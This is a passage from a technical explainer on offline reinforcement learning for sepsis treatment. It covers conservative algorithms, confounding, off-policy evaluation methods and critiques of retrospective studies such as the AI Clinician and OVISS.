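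*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based only on counts overly pessimistic and describes one that also depends on how much the results vary. If the next four hours are equally likely to move a patient's chance of survival to 0.75 or 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the main part of the penalty is 20 times smaller than 1/√n. The formula also needs a part that depends on the count alone, because a penalty based purely on variation would be zero for drug B, whose four patients all survived.

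### How practical algorithms enforce caution

Counting how often the records show each action in each state works when there are a few hundred states. When a network describes each patient by dozens of measurements, the same state almost never appears twice, so practical algorithms use other ways to estimate how well the records support an action.

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* removes rare actions before taking the maximum. In the version for separate dose levels, which Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, one network estimates G(a | s), the probability that the behaviour policy chooses action a in state s. The learner considers only actions for which

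G(a | s) / max over a′ of G(a′ | s) > τ

Drug B's ratio is 4/400, so any threshold τ above 0.01 excludes it. At τ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at τ = 1 it imitates the clinicians. On Atari games it matched or beat a version of the data-generating policy with the random moves removed, while many other offline methods did not. The 2018 paper proves that a batch-constrained learner does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that each action always has the same result, which is not true of patients.

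*Conservative Q-learning* keeps every action and changes what the network learns. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the loss

L(Q) = α E over s [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − E over a∼π_β of Q(s, a) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

Here π_β is the behaviour policy, y is the learning target, and α sets the strength of the caution. The last term is the usual fitting error. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising the bracket pushes down the highest values and pushes up the values of treatments that clinicians actually gave. For a single state, the minimum is at

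Q(s, a) = y − α ( p(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 )

where p is the probability of choosing a if choices are proportional to exp Q. With α at 0.01, drug B drops from 1.00 to about 0.57. Drug A rises very slightly, to 0.804. Kumar and colleagues warn that the values of common actions may come out too high in this way. Their guarantee is that, for a large enough α, the average value over the policy's own choices does not exceed the truth.

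*Implicit Q-learning* never asks the network about an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit a state value V(s) to the values of the recorded actions, using a lopsided squared error:

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best recorded action. In the two-drug example, τ = 0.9 gives V = 0.82, because only four patients received drug B and 400 received the other drug. The algorithm then trains Q towards r + γV(s′), which averages over lucky and unlucky results of the same treatment. It learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 3, the policy gives drug B to 1.8% of patients, compared with the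 1.0% who received it from clinicians. The policy would give B to most patients only if β were above 23.

All three methods depend on how common a treatment is relative to the alternatives, not directly on the number of patients. Suppose a state has only nine patients, and four of the five given A survive, as do all four given B. Because B is common in this state, each method at moderate settings gives the state a value close to 1.00 and uses that value to evaluate earlier decisions. A penalty of 1/√n, where n is the four patients given B, would reduce the value to 0.50.

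*Safe policy improvement* does use counts. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) set a minimum count N. The learned policy gives any treatment with fewer than N records exactly as often as the behaviour policy did, and gives the remaining probability to the best treatment with enough data. With N at 50, the policy gives drug B to 1% of patients, as before, and A to the rest. The policy must therefore keep giving a rare treatment even when its few results were terrible. A looser variant lets the policy use a rare treatment less often than clinicians did, but never more often. It loses the formal guarantee but was even safer in the experiments.

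The guarantee says that, with probability 1 − δ, the learned policy's return is at most ζ below that of the behaviour policy, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N) log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 750 states, 25 doses, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 17 billion observations of each dose in each state. Users therefore choose N by experiment. Laroche and colleagues also assume that the behaviour policy is known, but a hospital has to estimate it from many doctors' decisions.

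### Geometric pessimism in sepsis

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty based on distance to implicit Q-learning. The method represents each recorded decision as a point that combines the patient's measurements with the dose, then finds the average distance to the ten nearest points. The most typical 30% of decisions get no penalty. For the others, the algorithm subtracts an amount from the reward that grows with distance:

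r′ = r − λ max(0, U)

where U is the standardised distance and λ also increases with distance. Because the records do not change, a computer can calculate every penalty once, before training.

Wanjari trained policies on sepsis records from MIMIC-III with the usual 25 dose combinations:

| Measure | Implicit Q-learning | With geometric penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all decisions | 68.7% | 64.2% |
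| Agreement with clinicians, last few decisions | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated value compared with the clinicians' choices | −0.017 | +0.014 |
| Agreement on extreme doses | 98.4% | 97.9% |

Wanjari concludes that the penalty allowed the policy to improve on clinicians safely, but the evidence is weak. The same network that guided the policy's choices also estimated its gain in value, and the study includes no separate estimate of survival. The two networks also learned from different rewards, so their values are not directly comparable. Agreement at the end of a stay includes patients who died, and copying the last doses given to a dying patient is not a sign of good treatment. Wanjari did not test conservative Q-learning on the sepsis data.

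Wanjari proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance gives a value no higher than the truth, provided that true values differ only slightly between similar cases. This condition is close to the local generalisation that Plaut and colleagues assume, and it fails in the same way for two patients who differ only in a penicillin allergy. The proof applies to any dose, but the algorithm never penalises a dose that nobody gave, because it calculates penalties only for doses in the records.

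### Confounding by indication

More data reduces the sampling error that pessimism guards against. It does not remove bias from the way doctors choose treatments. Suppose the computer puts 1,000 patients in one state because it cannot see that half of them are much sicker:

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 405 of 450 survive (90%) | 46 of 50 survive (92%) |
| More ill | 25 of 50 survive (50%) | 270 of 450 survive (60%) |
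| All patients | 430 of 500 survive (86%) | 316 of 500 survive (63%) |

The high dose is better for both groups, but it looks much worse overall because doctors gave it mainly to the sicker patients. Both doses have the same penalty, 0.045, so the learner still chooses the low dose, which has a penalised score of 0.82 against 0.59 for the high dose. A hundred times as many records would shrink the penalty, but the learner would still make the same mistake.

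Jin and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the recorded state and action. In this case, it also depends on severity, which nobody recorded.

Liu and colleagues found this bias in their sepsis policies, which recommended too little treatment when a state mixed patients of different severity. They also measured uncertainty by bootstrapping, or retraining on many random resamples of the patients. By that measure, 69.9% of the clinicians' decisions were worse than the program's recommendations, with 99% confidence. But they acknowledge that bootstrapping cannot detect the bias, because every resample contains it.

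They tried to remedy this by defining the states better. They weighted each measurement by how closely it tracked treatment, diagnosis and death, and then grouped similar patients. Within each new state, patients with and without septic shock had received more similar vasopressor doses than before, which suggests that the states captured more of what doctors were responding to. This was only a partial solution. Even with the new states, the estimated value of giving every patient no vasopressors and the least fluid did not differ significantly from that of the clinicians' policy. Either these treatments made almost no difference on average, or much of the bias remained.

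Another reply is sensitivity analysis, in which one assumes a limit on the possible bias and checks whether the conclusion still holds. If hidden severity could shift each survival rate in the table by up to 15 percentage points, the low dose saves between 71% and 100% of patients and the high dose between 48% and 78%. The ranges overlap, so the records are not enough to determine which dose is better. Unlike a sampling penalty, this allowance for bias does not shrink as records accumulate. The limit has to come from medical judgement because it cannot be estimated from the records.

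*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) also describes methods that use proxy variables, recorded measurements that carry information about the hidden factor. Under further assumptions, these methods can give valid ranges for a policy's value, though the ranges are wider than without hidden factors. Steier adds that pessimism also does not help when the model has the wrong form. A network that cannot represent the true values may be wrong about common treatments even though its uncertainty about them is low.

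### Existing practice as a limit

Pessimism can also perpetuate a hospital's existing practices. Kumar and colleagues prove that conservative Q-learning is equivalent to maximising the estimated return minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy, which here is how clinicians chose the treatments in the records. Liu and colleagues' program could not recommend vasopressors in any state where no clinician had given them. If a hospital had resuscitated every patient with starch, a cautious learner would have recommended starch too. If clinicians follow such a policy, the next set of records will contain even fewer alternative treatments.

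Defenders of these methods can answer that a cautious policy can use parts of different courses of treatment instead of copying one in full. If one doctor handles the first day well and another the second, an algorithm that passes values back over several steps can combine the two good days, even if no patient had both doctors. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods without this ability did very badly on simulated tasks that required it. Doctors give sepsis patients widely varying volumes of fluid, so the records contain many alternatives to combine.

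Newer algorithms are also designed to avoid unnecessary caution. Conservative Q-learning values an action using one recorded step and its own estimate of what follows. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use longer recorded sequences. They prove that their method performs at least as well as the behaviour policy while reducing excess pessimism, and it beat existing one-step methods on D4RL, a standard benchmark made up largely of simulated robot tasks. They did not test it on clinical data.

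No algorithm can recover information that the records lack. For one well-studied class of problems, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than pessimism in the worst case. Finding out whether an untried treatment is better requires new data, which in medicine usually means a trial.

Rarity is also a poor measure of danger. A treatment may be rare because it is new, expensive or in short supply, and a common treatment may be harmful, as starch was. Doctors do avoid doses they know to be dangerous, so rarity carries some information, but the penalty is the same whatever the reason a treatment is rare.

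The penalty is better understood as a measure of ignorance than of harm. When a mistake could be permanent, ignorance is a good reason not to let a program choose a treatment, but it is not evidence that a doctor with other reasons to choose it is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore display three groups of doses: those the program accepts, those it rejects as worse, and those absent from its data. A clinician can then see whether the program has evidence against a dose or no evidence at all. Detecting common but harmful treatments requires a separate estimate of harm, such as the death values used in the dead-end rule, and confounding can bias that estimate too.

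### Worst cases

A policy can be disastrous for some patients even if its average outcome is reliably good. Suppose every patient on drug C spends 70 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. On drug D, 90% of patients have 80 such days and the other 10% die at once. The average is 70 days for C and 72 for D. If each drug has 400 records, a penalty based on the number of records is the same for both, so D still scores higher. More records would make the averages more certain but would not prevent any of the deaths.

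One alternative is a *constrained* objective:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If the cost is 1 for each death and 0 otherwise, a limit of 5% rules out drug D. Where data are thin, a pessimistic method must raise its estimate of the cost rather than lower it. Even if no patient has died on a treatment, a hospital needs 59 recorded patients before it can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 5%. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) combines such constraints with the rule of falling back on the behaviour policy where counts are low. These constraints limit only the average, so a policy can keep deaths below 5% overall while 30% of some small group die.

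*Risk-sensitive* objectives are based on the distribution of outcomes instead. A common one is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among the worst-off share of patients. For the worst 10%, it is 70 days on drug C and zero on drug D, so a learner that maximises it chooses C. But if the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 40% of patients die, the worst 10% all score −1. The CVaR would stay at −1 even if a new policy saved a quarter of the patients who would have died. A finer outcome, such as days alive or lasting organ damage, avoids this problem.

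It also matters which worst cases a study measures. Laroche and colleagues repeated training on 100,000 randomly generated datasets and reported conditional value at risk (CVaR), in this case the average performance across the worst 1% of training runs. This measures how badly an unlucky dataset can mislead the algorithm, but not what happens to the worst-off patients under a policy that is good on average.

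Estimating the worst outcomes for patients takes far more data than estimating an average. In these records, 400 patients took drug A, so an estimate of its worst 1% of outcomes relies on only four people, the same number who took drug B.

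## Estimating what an untried policy would do

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past patients to estimate how patients would fare under a policy that nobody has followed. Because the records show only what happened under the treatments clinicians chose, a method must give some patients more weight than others or predict the results of treatments they did not receive. Researchers should evaluate the policy on patients whose records were not used to train it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the estimate can be biased if the same records are used for both training and evaluation.

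### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* gives the most weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. At each decision, it divides the probability that the new policy π chooses the recorded action by the probability that the behaviour policy π_b chose it. It then multiplies these ratios over the patient's stay and averages the weighted returns G over n patients:

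w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

If clinicians gave a dose to a quarter of the patients in a given clinical state and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who got the dose counts four times in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average if the probabilities used for the clinicians' choices are right and the records include the actions the policy would take.

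Multiplying the weights over many decisions makes the estimate imprecise. Suppose a policy specifies one action at each of ten decisions, and clinicians chose that action half the time. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy at all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so among 10,000 patients about ten match. Each of them has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. If eight of the ten survive, the estimated survival rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to about 3 percentage points either way would require about 700,000 patients. With 18 decisions, as in the three-day example of septic shock, only one patient in 262,144 would match.

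The basic formula can also give impossible answers. If 12 patients happen to match and 10 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 10 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 102%. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of by n:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The estimate is now 10/12, or 83%. The weighted version is more stable, but it is biased when data are scarce. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's own outcome, which on average equals the clinicians' result. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes this pattern in a related estimator, whose average moves from the old policy's value towards the new one's as records accumulate. A harmful policy with few matching patients can therefore look about as good as current practice.

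Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found these problems in sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They repeatedly trained a policy on 80% of the patients and tested it on the remaining 3,855. On average, only 25 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay gives the policy fewer chances to disagree with the clinicians. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

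With one weighted estimator, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluid or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had needed neither.

### Effective sample size

The ten matching patients in the example all have the same weight, so it is easy to see that the estimate is only as precise as one from ten patients. When weights vary, researchers calculate the *effective sample size*. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) describes it as the number of evenly weighted observations that would give a mean with the same variance. The usual formula is

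ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 10, but 1,000 patients give only 4 if one has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. Gottesman and colleagues' count of 25 included every patient with a non-zero weight, so this formula would give them an effective sample size of at most 25.

The effective sample can be small even when each patient faces few decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, with only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments. The effective sample size was about 94 of the 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. One likely reason is that clinicians used the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest, so a policy that favours a rare treatment gives a few patients very large weights.

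Researchers often *soften* a policy to use more of the data, letting it depart from its recommendation with a small probability ε at each decision. In the ten-decision example with two possible actions, setting ε to 0.01 raises the effective sample size only from 10 to 12. Setting it to 0.1 raises it to 71, but the softened policy then follows the original recommendations at all ten decisions for only 35% of patients, so part of the gain in precision comes from evaluating a different policy.

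Gottesman and colleagues see a use in medicine for programs that show a doctor several acceptable doses. Such a program is easier to evaluate than one that recommends a single dose, and it leaves room for clinical judgement.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) predicts outcomes instead of searching for matching patients. It holds the policy fixed and trains a separate model of its value. In round k, the target for each recorded decision is

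yₜ = rₜ + γ Σₐ π(a | sₜ₊₁) Q̂ₖ₋₁(sₜ₊₁, a)

The first round learns to predict only the immediate reward, and each later round extends the prediction by one step. After ten rounds, a death at the tenth decision can affect the predicted value of the first. The final estimate is the average prediction for patients at their first decision. The formula resembles the one for Q-learning, but it uses the predicted value of the new policy's next action instead of the highest predicted value, so it does not keep selecting treatments whose results looked best by chance.

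FQE also needs much less overlap between the policy and past practice. In the ten-decision example, about 5,000 patients received the recommended action at any one decision. FQE learns from all of them, including those whose treatment differed from the policy at other decisions. In effect, it can combine one patient's first day with another's second. This is valid only if the recorded state includes everything about the first day that affects the second. If five litres of fluid have strained a patient's lungs and the state leaves that out, FQE may combine that patient's first day with the second day of someone whose lungs are healthy.

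The model's typical failure is extrapolation error, a confident prediction where there is little data. For example, if only four patients are recorded as taking drug B and all four survived, the model can estimate a survival rate close to 100%. Jiang and Li add that if the model cannot represent the true values, the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

A related method learns a model of how patients' conditions change and then simulates the policy in that model. Gottesman and colleagues used it to estimate a policy's value at about 70, although saving every patient would have scored only about 50 at the usual length of stay. The model predicted no deaths and much shorter stays.

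Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is still a better guide to how a policy would perform than the values the learner produced while choosing that policy. Rhee found that, across about 450 training runs, those values were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates.

### Doubly robust estimates

*Doubly robust* estimators start from a model's predictions and use importance weights to correct them. In Jiang and Li's version, the estimate at each step is

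V̂ₜᴰᴿ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γ V̂ₜ₊₁ᴰᴿ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where ρₜ is the probability ratio for that one decision. The bracket is the model's error on a real patient.

Suppose that, for a single decision, the model predicts a dose will save 90% of patients. Clinicians gave that dose to 100 of 1,000 similar patients, and 80 survived. Each of the 100 has a weight of 10, and the prediction was 0.10 too high on average, so the correction is 100 × 10 × (−0.10) / 1,000 = −0.10. The final estimate is 80%. In principle, only the model or the weights need to be right, because a correct model's errors average zero whatever the weights, and correct weights remove the model's error.

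Over many decisions, the correction depends on the same few patients as importance sampling does, so it can vary widely. Researchers sometimes cap the largest ratios to prevent this, but capping leaves more of the model's error uncorrected. If the model and the weights are both somewhat wrong, combining them can give a worse estimate than using either one alone.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a system in which a language model proposes doses and a separate network selects among them. On MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate of the system's value was 0.214 above that of the clinicians' policy (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE agreed. But they acknowledge that weights for whole stays can become concentrated on a few patients, and their evaluation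 capped some of the ratios. FQE also relies on a value model, so its agreement confirms less when the doubly robust estimate depends more on its own value model than on the outcomes of patients who were treated as the policy advises. Zhao notes more generally that agreement between estimators is useful as a diagnostic but does not test the assumptions they share.

### How well the methods rank policies

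Researchers can determine which method is most accurate only in a simulation, where they can know the true value of each policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple sepsis simulator with five variables (diabetes, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They trained 96 policies with different settings, then used each method to rank them from the records of 10,000 other simulated patients. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

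| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| Learner's own values | Below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method sometimes selected a policy whose value was more than 0.5 below the best, on a scale where death scores −1 and survival +1. Every method in the first four rows usually ranked a near-best policy in its top five. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using weighted importance sampling, which takes little computation, to narrow the list to about 24 policies, then using FQE to choose among them. In their tests, this matched or beat FQE alone unless there were very few records.

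The simulation made the task easier for all of these methods by assigning treatments at random. The records therefore covered every action, and no hidden factors influenced treatment. When Tang and Wiens made the simulated clinicians' choices nearly optimal and less varied, the methods chose slightly worse policies. A good ranking also does not show whether the best candidate is better than current practice.

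*DT²* (2026) argues that FQE can be biased for policies far from the data, but that the errors tend to cancel when it is used to compare two policies. That is plausible for two similar learned policies. But a hospital needs to know how a learned policy compares with its own clinicians. The records show the clinicians' results almost directly, so the estimate for the clinicians has little error to cancel the error in the estimate for the learned policy.

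Outside medicine, FQE's advantage is less clear. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) tested 33 estimators in eight environments, including a driving game and several mazes and graphs, and found that none was consistently best. FQE came within 10% of the best method in 23.7% of conditions, and a hybrid that switches between FQE and a doubly robust estimate did so in 30.0%. Hybrids did much better than direct methods such as FQE when the researchers hid part of the state. Hospital records always leave out part of the patient's state, so the ranking that Tang and Wiens found may not hold there.

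Real patient records don't show how an untried policy would have performed, so researchers cannot check an estimate against the true result. Rhee's comparison with FQE confirms that learners overestimate their own policies, but it cannot show that FQE is accurate. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied weighted importance sampling and FQE to policies from three algorithms and found widely varying estimates with overlapping confidence intervals. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) ran over 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that the apparent performance of learned policies changed considerably with the evaluation method, and that random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones.

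### What every estimator assumes

All of these methods need coverage, and researchers can at least check it. They can inspect the importance weights and count the patients whose data support each recommendation, then restrict the policy to treatments with enough data. The weights should average about 1. A much lower average means that the policy would give some patients treatments that nobody like them received.

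The methods also need records of every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and hospital records often miss some. For example, when staff move a dying patient to comfort care, they may stop vasopressors, and the database may not record the decision. The data would then show only that the drug was stopped and the patient died. Doubly robust methods don't fix this, because the outcome model and the weights are missing the same information.

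The state, which is the summary of the patient that a policy uses to choose treatment, may omit important facts that the database contains. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements, trained a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The resulting policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Differences this large suggest that the groups did not capture what mattered, although some of the choices may have been nearly equivalent. Grouping events into four-hour blocks can also hide whether a dose came before or after a change in blood pressure.

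The recorded treatment may be wrong too. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimated the effect of always or never giving intravenous fluid to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using an organ-failure score on which lower is better. An estimator that combines FQE with importance weights gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with overlapping confidence intervals. A new estimator that allows for hidden actions gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. We can't tell which estimator is right because the true values are unknown, but the conclusion about fluid depends on how much one trusts the treatment record.

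### Bounds on hidden confounding

Sensitivity analysis can also show how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) measure this strength with Γ, the most by which the factor can multiply the odds that a clinician chooses one treatment over another. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding.

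Even weak confounding can build up over repeated decisions. Suppose a drug has no effect and half of the patients will survive. Clinicians have a slight sense of which ones, so at each decision they give the drug to 55% of the future survivors and 45% of the others, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.5. After ten decisions, 88% of the patients who received the drug every time survive, compared with 12% of those who never received it. After 18 decisions, the figures are 97% and 3%. Off-policy evaluation would attribute the entire difference to the drug.

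Namkoong and colleagues therefore derive useful bounds only for cases where hidden factors affect a single decision. In their example, undiagnosed heart failure might delay the first dose of antibiotics by making sepsis harder to recognise. In a simulation with a true Γ of 5, they compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Their bound supported the conclusion that giving antibiotics was better up to an assumed Γ of 5.6. A cruder bound, which scales every patient's weight by the worst possible amount, supported it only up to 1.75.

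The assumption of one confounded decision fits antibiotics better than fluids and vasopressors, because clinicians adjust those repeatedly after looking at the patient.

The *E-value* is a simpler measure, which epidemiologists designed for comparing two groups. It relies on a result in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). If a hidden factor has a risk ratio of A with the treatment and B with the outcome, it can distort the observed risk ratio by at most AB/(A + B − 1). The E-value is the smallest strength that both associations would need in order to explain the whole result:

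E = RR + √( RR (RR − 1) )

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that risk ratios below 1 must be inverted before the E-value is calculated. If mortality is 30% in one group and 20% in the other, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 2.37. A move to comfort care could easily be more strongly associated than that with both stopping treatment and death. If the mortality rates are instead 20% and 19%, the E-value is 1.29, so quite a weak hidden factor could account for the difference.

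Applying the E-value to a learned policy is harder, because a difference in policy value is not a risk ratio. Rhee converted the difference to a risk ratio by dividing the estimated gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. A gain of 0.0101 then had an E-value of 18.37, which seems extremely robust, although the gain would be only 0.06 of a grade on a seven-grade scale if all of it were in disability. With this conversion, the E-value also rises whenever the estimate becomes more precise, even if the effect stays the same size. Rhee used the example to show that a misleading gain can have a high E-value, here because the reward itself was confounded.

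### Concordance analysis

In a *concordance analysis*, researchers measure how closely each patient's treatment happened to match the policy, then compare outcomes between patients whose treatment matched and those whose treatment did not. They do not estimate the policy's value. Unlike off-policy evaluation, a simple concordance analysis does not try to make the matching patients representative of all patients.

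Suppose 700 patients are mildly ill, none receives a vasopressor, and 10% die. Another 300 are severely ill, all receive one, and 40% die. These data provide no evidence about what would happen to a severely ill patient without the drug. Yet a policy of never giving vasopressors would seem to prevent most deaths, because mortality is 10% among patients whose care matched the policy and 40% among the rest. Importance weights would at least reveal the gap in the data, because they would average 0.7 instead of 1.

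Concordance tends to make policies look better than they are. Patients with mild illness often get little treatment, and many policies recommend little treatment for them, so their care is likely to match the policy and they usually survive. If every treatment decision must match, short stays are also more likely to count.

A common version plots mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given. The curve is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses match. Gottesman and colleagues found this shape for their learned sepsis policy, then drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both gave similar U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

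The way the doses were divided into levels helps explain this. The non-zero levels were quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given, and a few of those doses were very large. Most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so a large difference between the recommended and given doses meant the patient had received a large dose, usually because they were very ill.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similarly ill patients at each decision, but this requires the same assumptions about coverage and hidden confounders as off-policy evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues advise against relying on such plots. Anyone who uses one can make the same plot for random treatment and for no treatment, and disregard the result if those policies look just as good.

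## Retrospective studies that report better treatment

The best-known evidence that a learned policy could treat patients better than doctors comes from the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors in sepsis. That evidence includes the kind of plot that Gottesman and colleagues advise against.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. They sorted patients into states in 500 different ways and learned a policy from each. They estimated each policy's value on the remaining Boston patients with weighted importance sampling and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit.

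In the other hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Leaving discounting aside, these values correspond to mortality of about 8% and 22%. Cutting mortality by almost two thirds would be extraordinary in a disease for which, as the 2018 paper notes, attempts to develop new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. The policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time.

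In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London announced that an AI system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. The evaluation could not establish this for individual decisions, because nobody saw what would have happened if the patient had been treated differently.

Testing the policy on records from other hospitals guards against choosing one of 500 that scored well only by chance. But doctors everywhere give more drugs to sicker patients, so both sets of records share a bias that this testing does not remove. The computer also had some laboratory results before the doctors could have seen them.

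The second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the doses diverged in either direction. Vasopressor doses matched closely 58% of the time. Clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the policy would have given none 70% of the time, so both must have chosen none at least 53% of the time. If all these percentages cover the same time blocks, over nine tenths of the matches were periods when the patient received no vasopressor and the policy recommended none. These patients would probably do well whether or not the policy was good.

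Gottesman and colleagues had already found that random doses and no treatment produced much the same curve as a learned sepsis policy of this type. Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, examined the system's advice for individual patients, which can be strange in ways that averages hide. The policy chooses a dose for each of its 750 states separately, so a small change in one measurement can move a patient into a neighbouring state with a very different dose.

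Komorowski, Celi and colleagues followed up these and other reviews with a more detailed account of the system in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A fuller account can clear up misunderstandings, but it cannot show how similar patients fare when they are randomly assigned to receive the recommended dose or not. The original paper had already called for clinical trials.

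### When to start vasopressin

Vasopressin is a hormone that tightens blood vessels through a different mechanism from noradrenaline. Doctors usually add it when noradrenaline alone does not keep blood pressure up, but no trial has established the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the best time from the records of 14,453 patients already on noradrenaline in 232 US hospitals. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 628 others there and 10,217 elsewhere.

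Each hour, the rule either starts vasopressin or waits. The table compares it with clinicians' practice in the hospitals outside California. The figures are medians at the time the drug was started, except for the share of patients. The SOFA score measures organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
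| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Noradrenaline dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (millimoles per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the held-back California patients alone, the estimated difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). The researchers also compared hours in which care matched the rule with hours in which it did not, after weighting patients to balance their recorded characteristics. The odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) when care matched the rule. Matching care was also associated with less kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but not with a difference in ventilator use.

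The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

### What the vasopressin rule was rewarded for

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, lists the components of the reward. Death subtracts 20 points, and each hour survived adds 1. A fall in the SOFA score over the next six hours adds 3 points. A fall in lactate, a fall in the noradrenaline dose and recovery from low blood pressure add 1 point each.

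On the survival and death terms alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44, as The Bottom Line points out. The look-ahead terms can also count one improvement several times. If the program repeats the six-hour comparison every hour, a single lasting fall in the SOFA score adds 3 points in each of six hours, for a total of 18, almost as many as a death subtracts.

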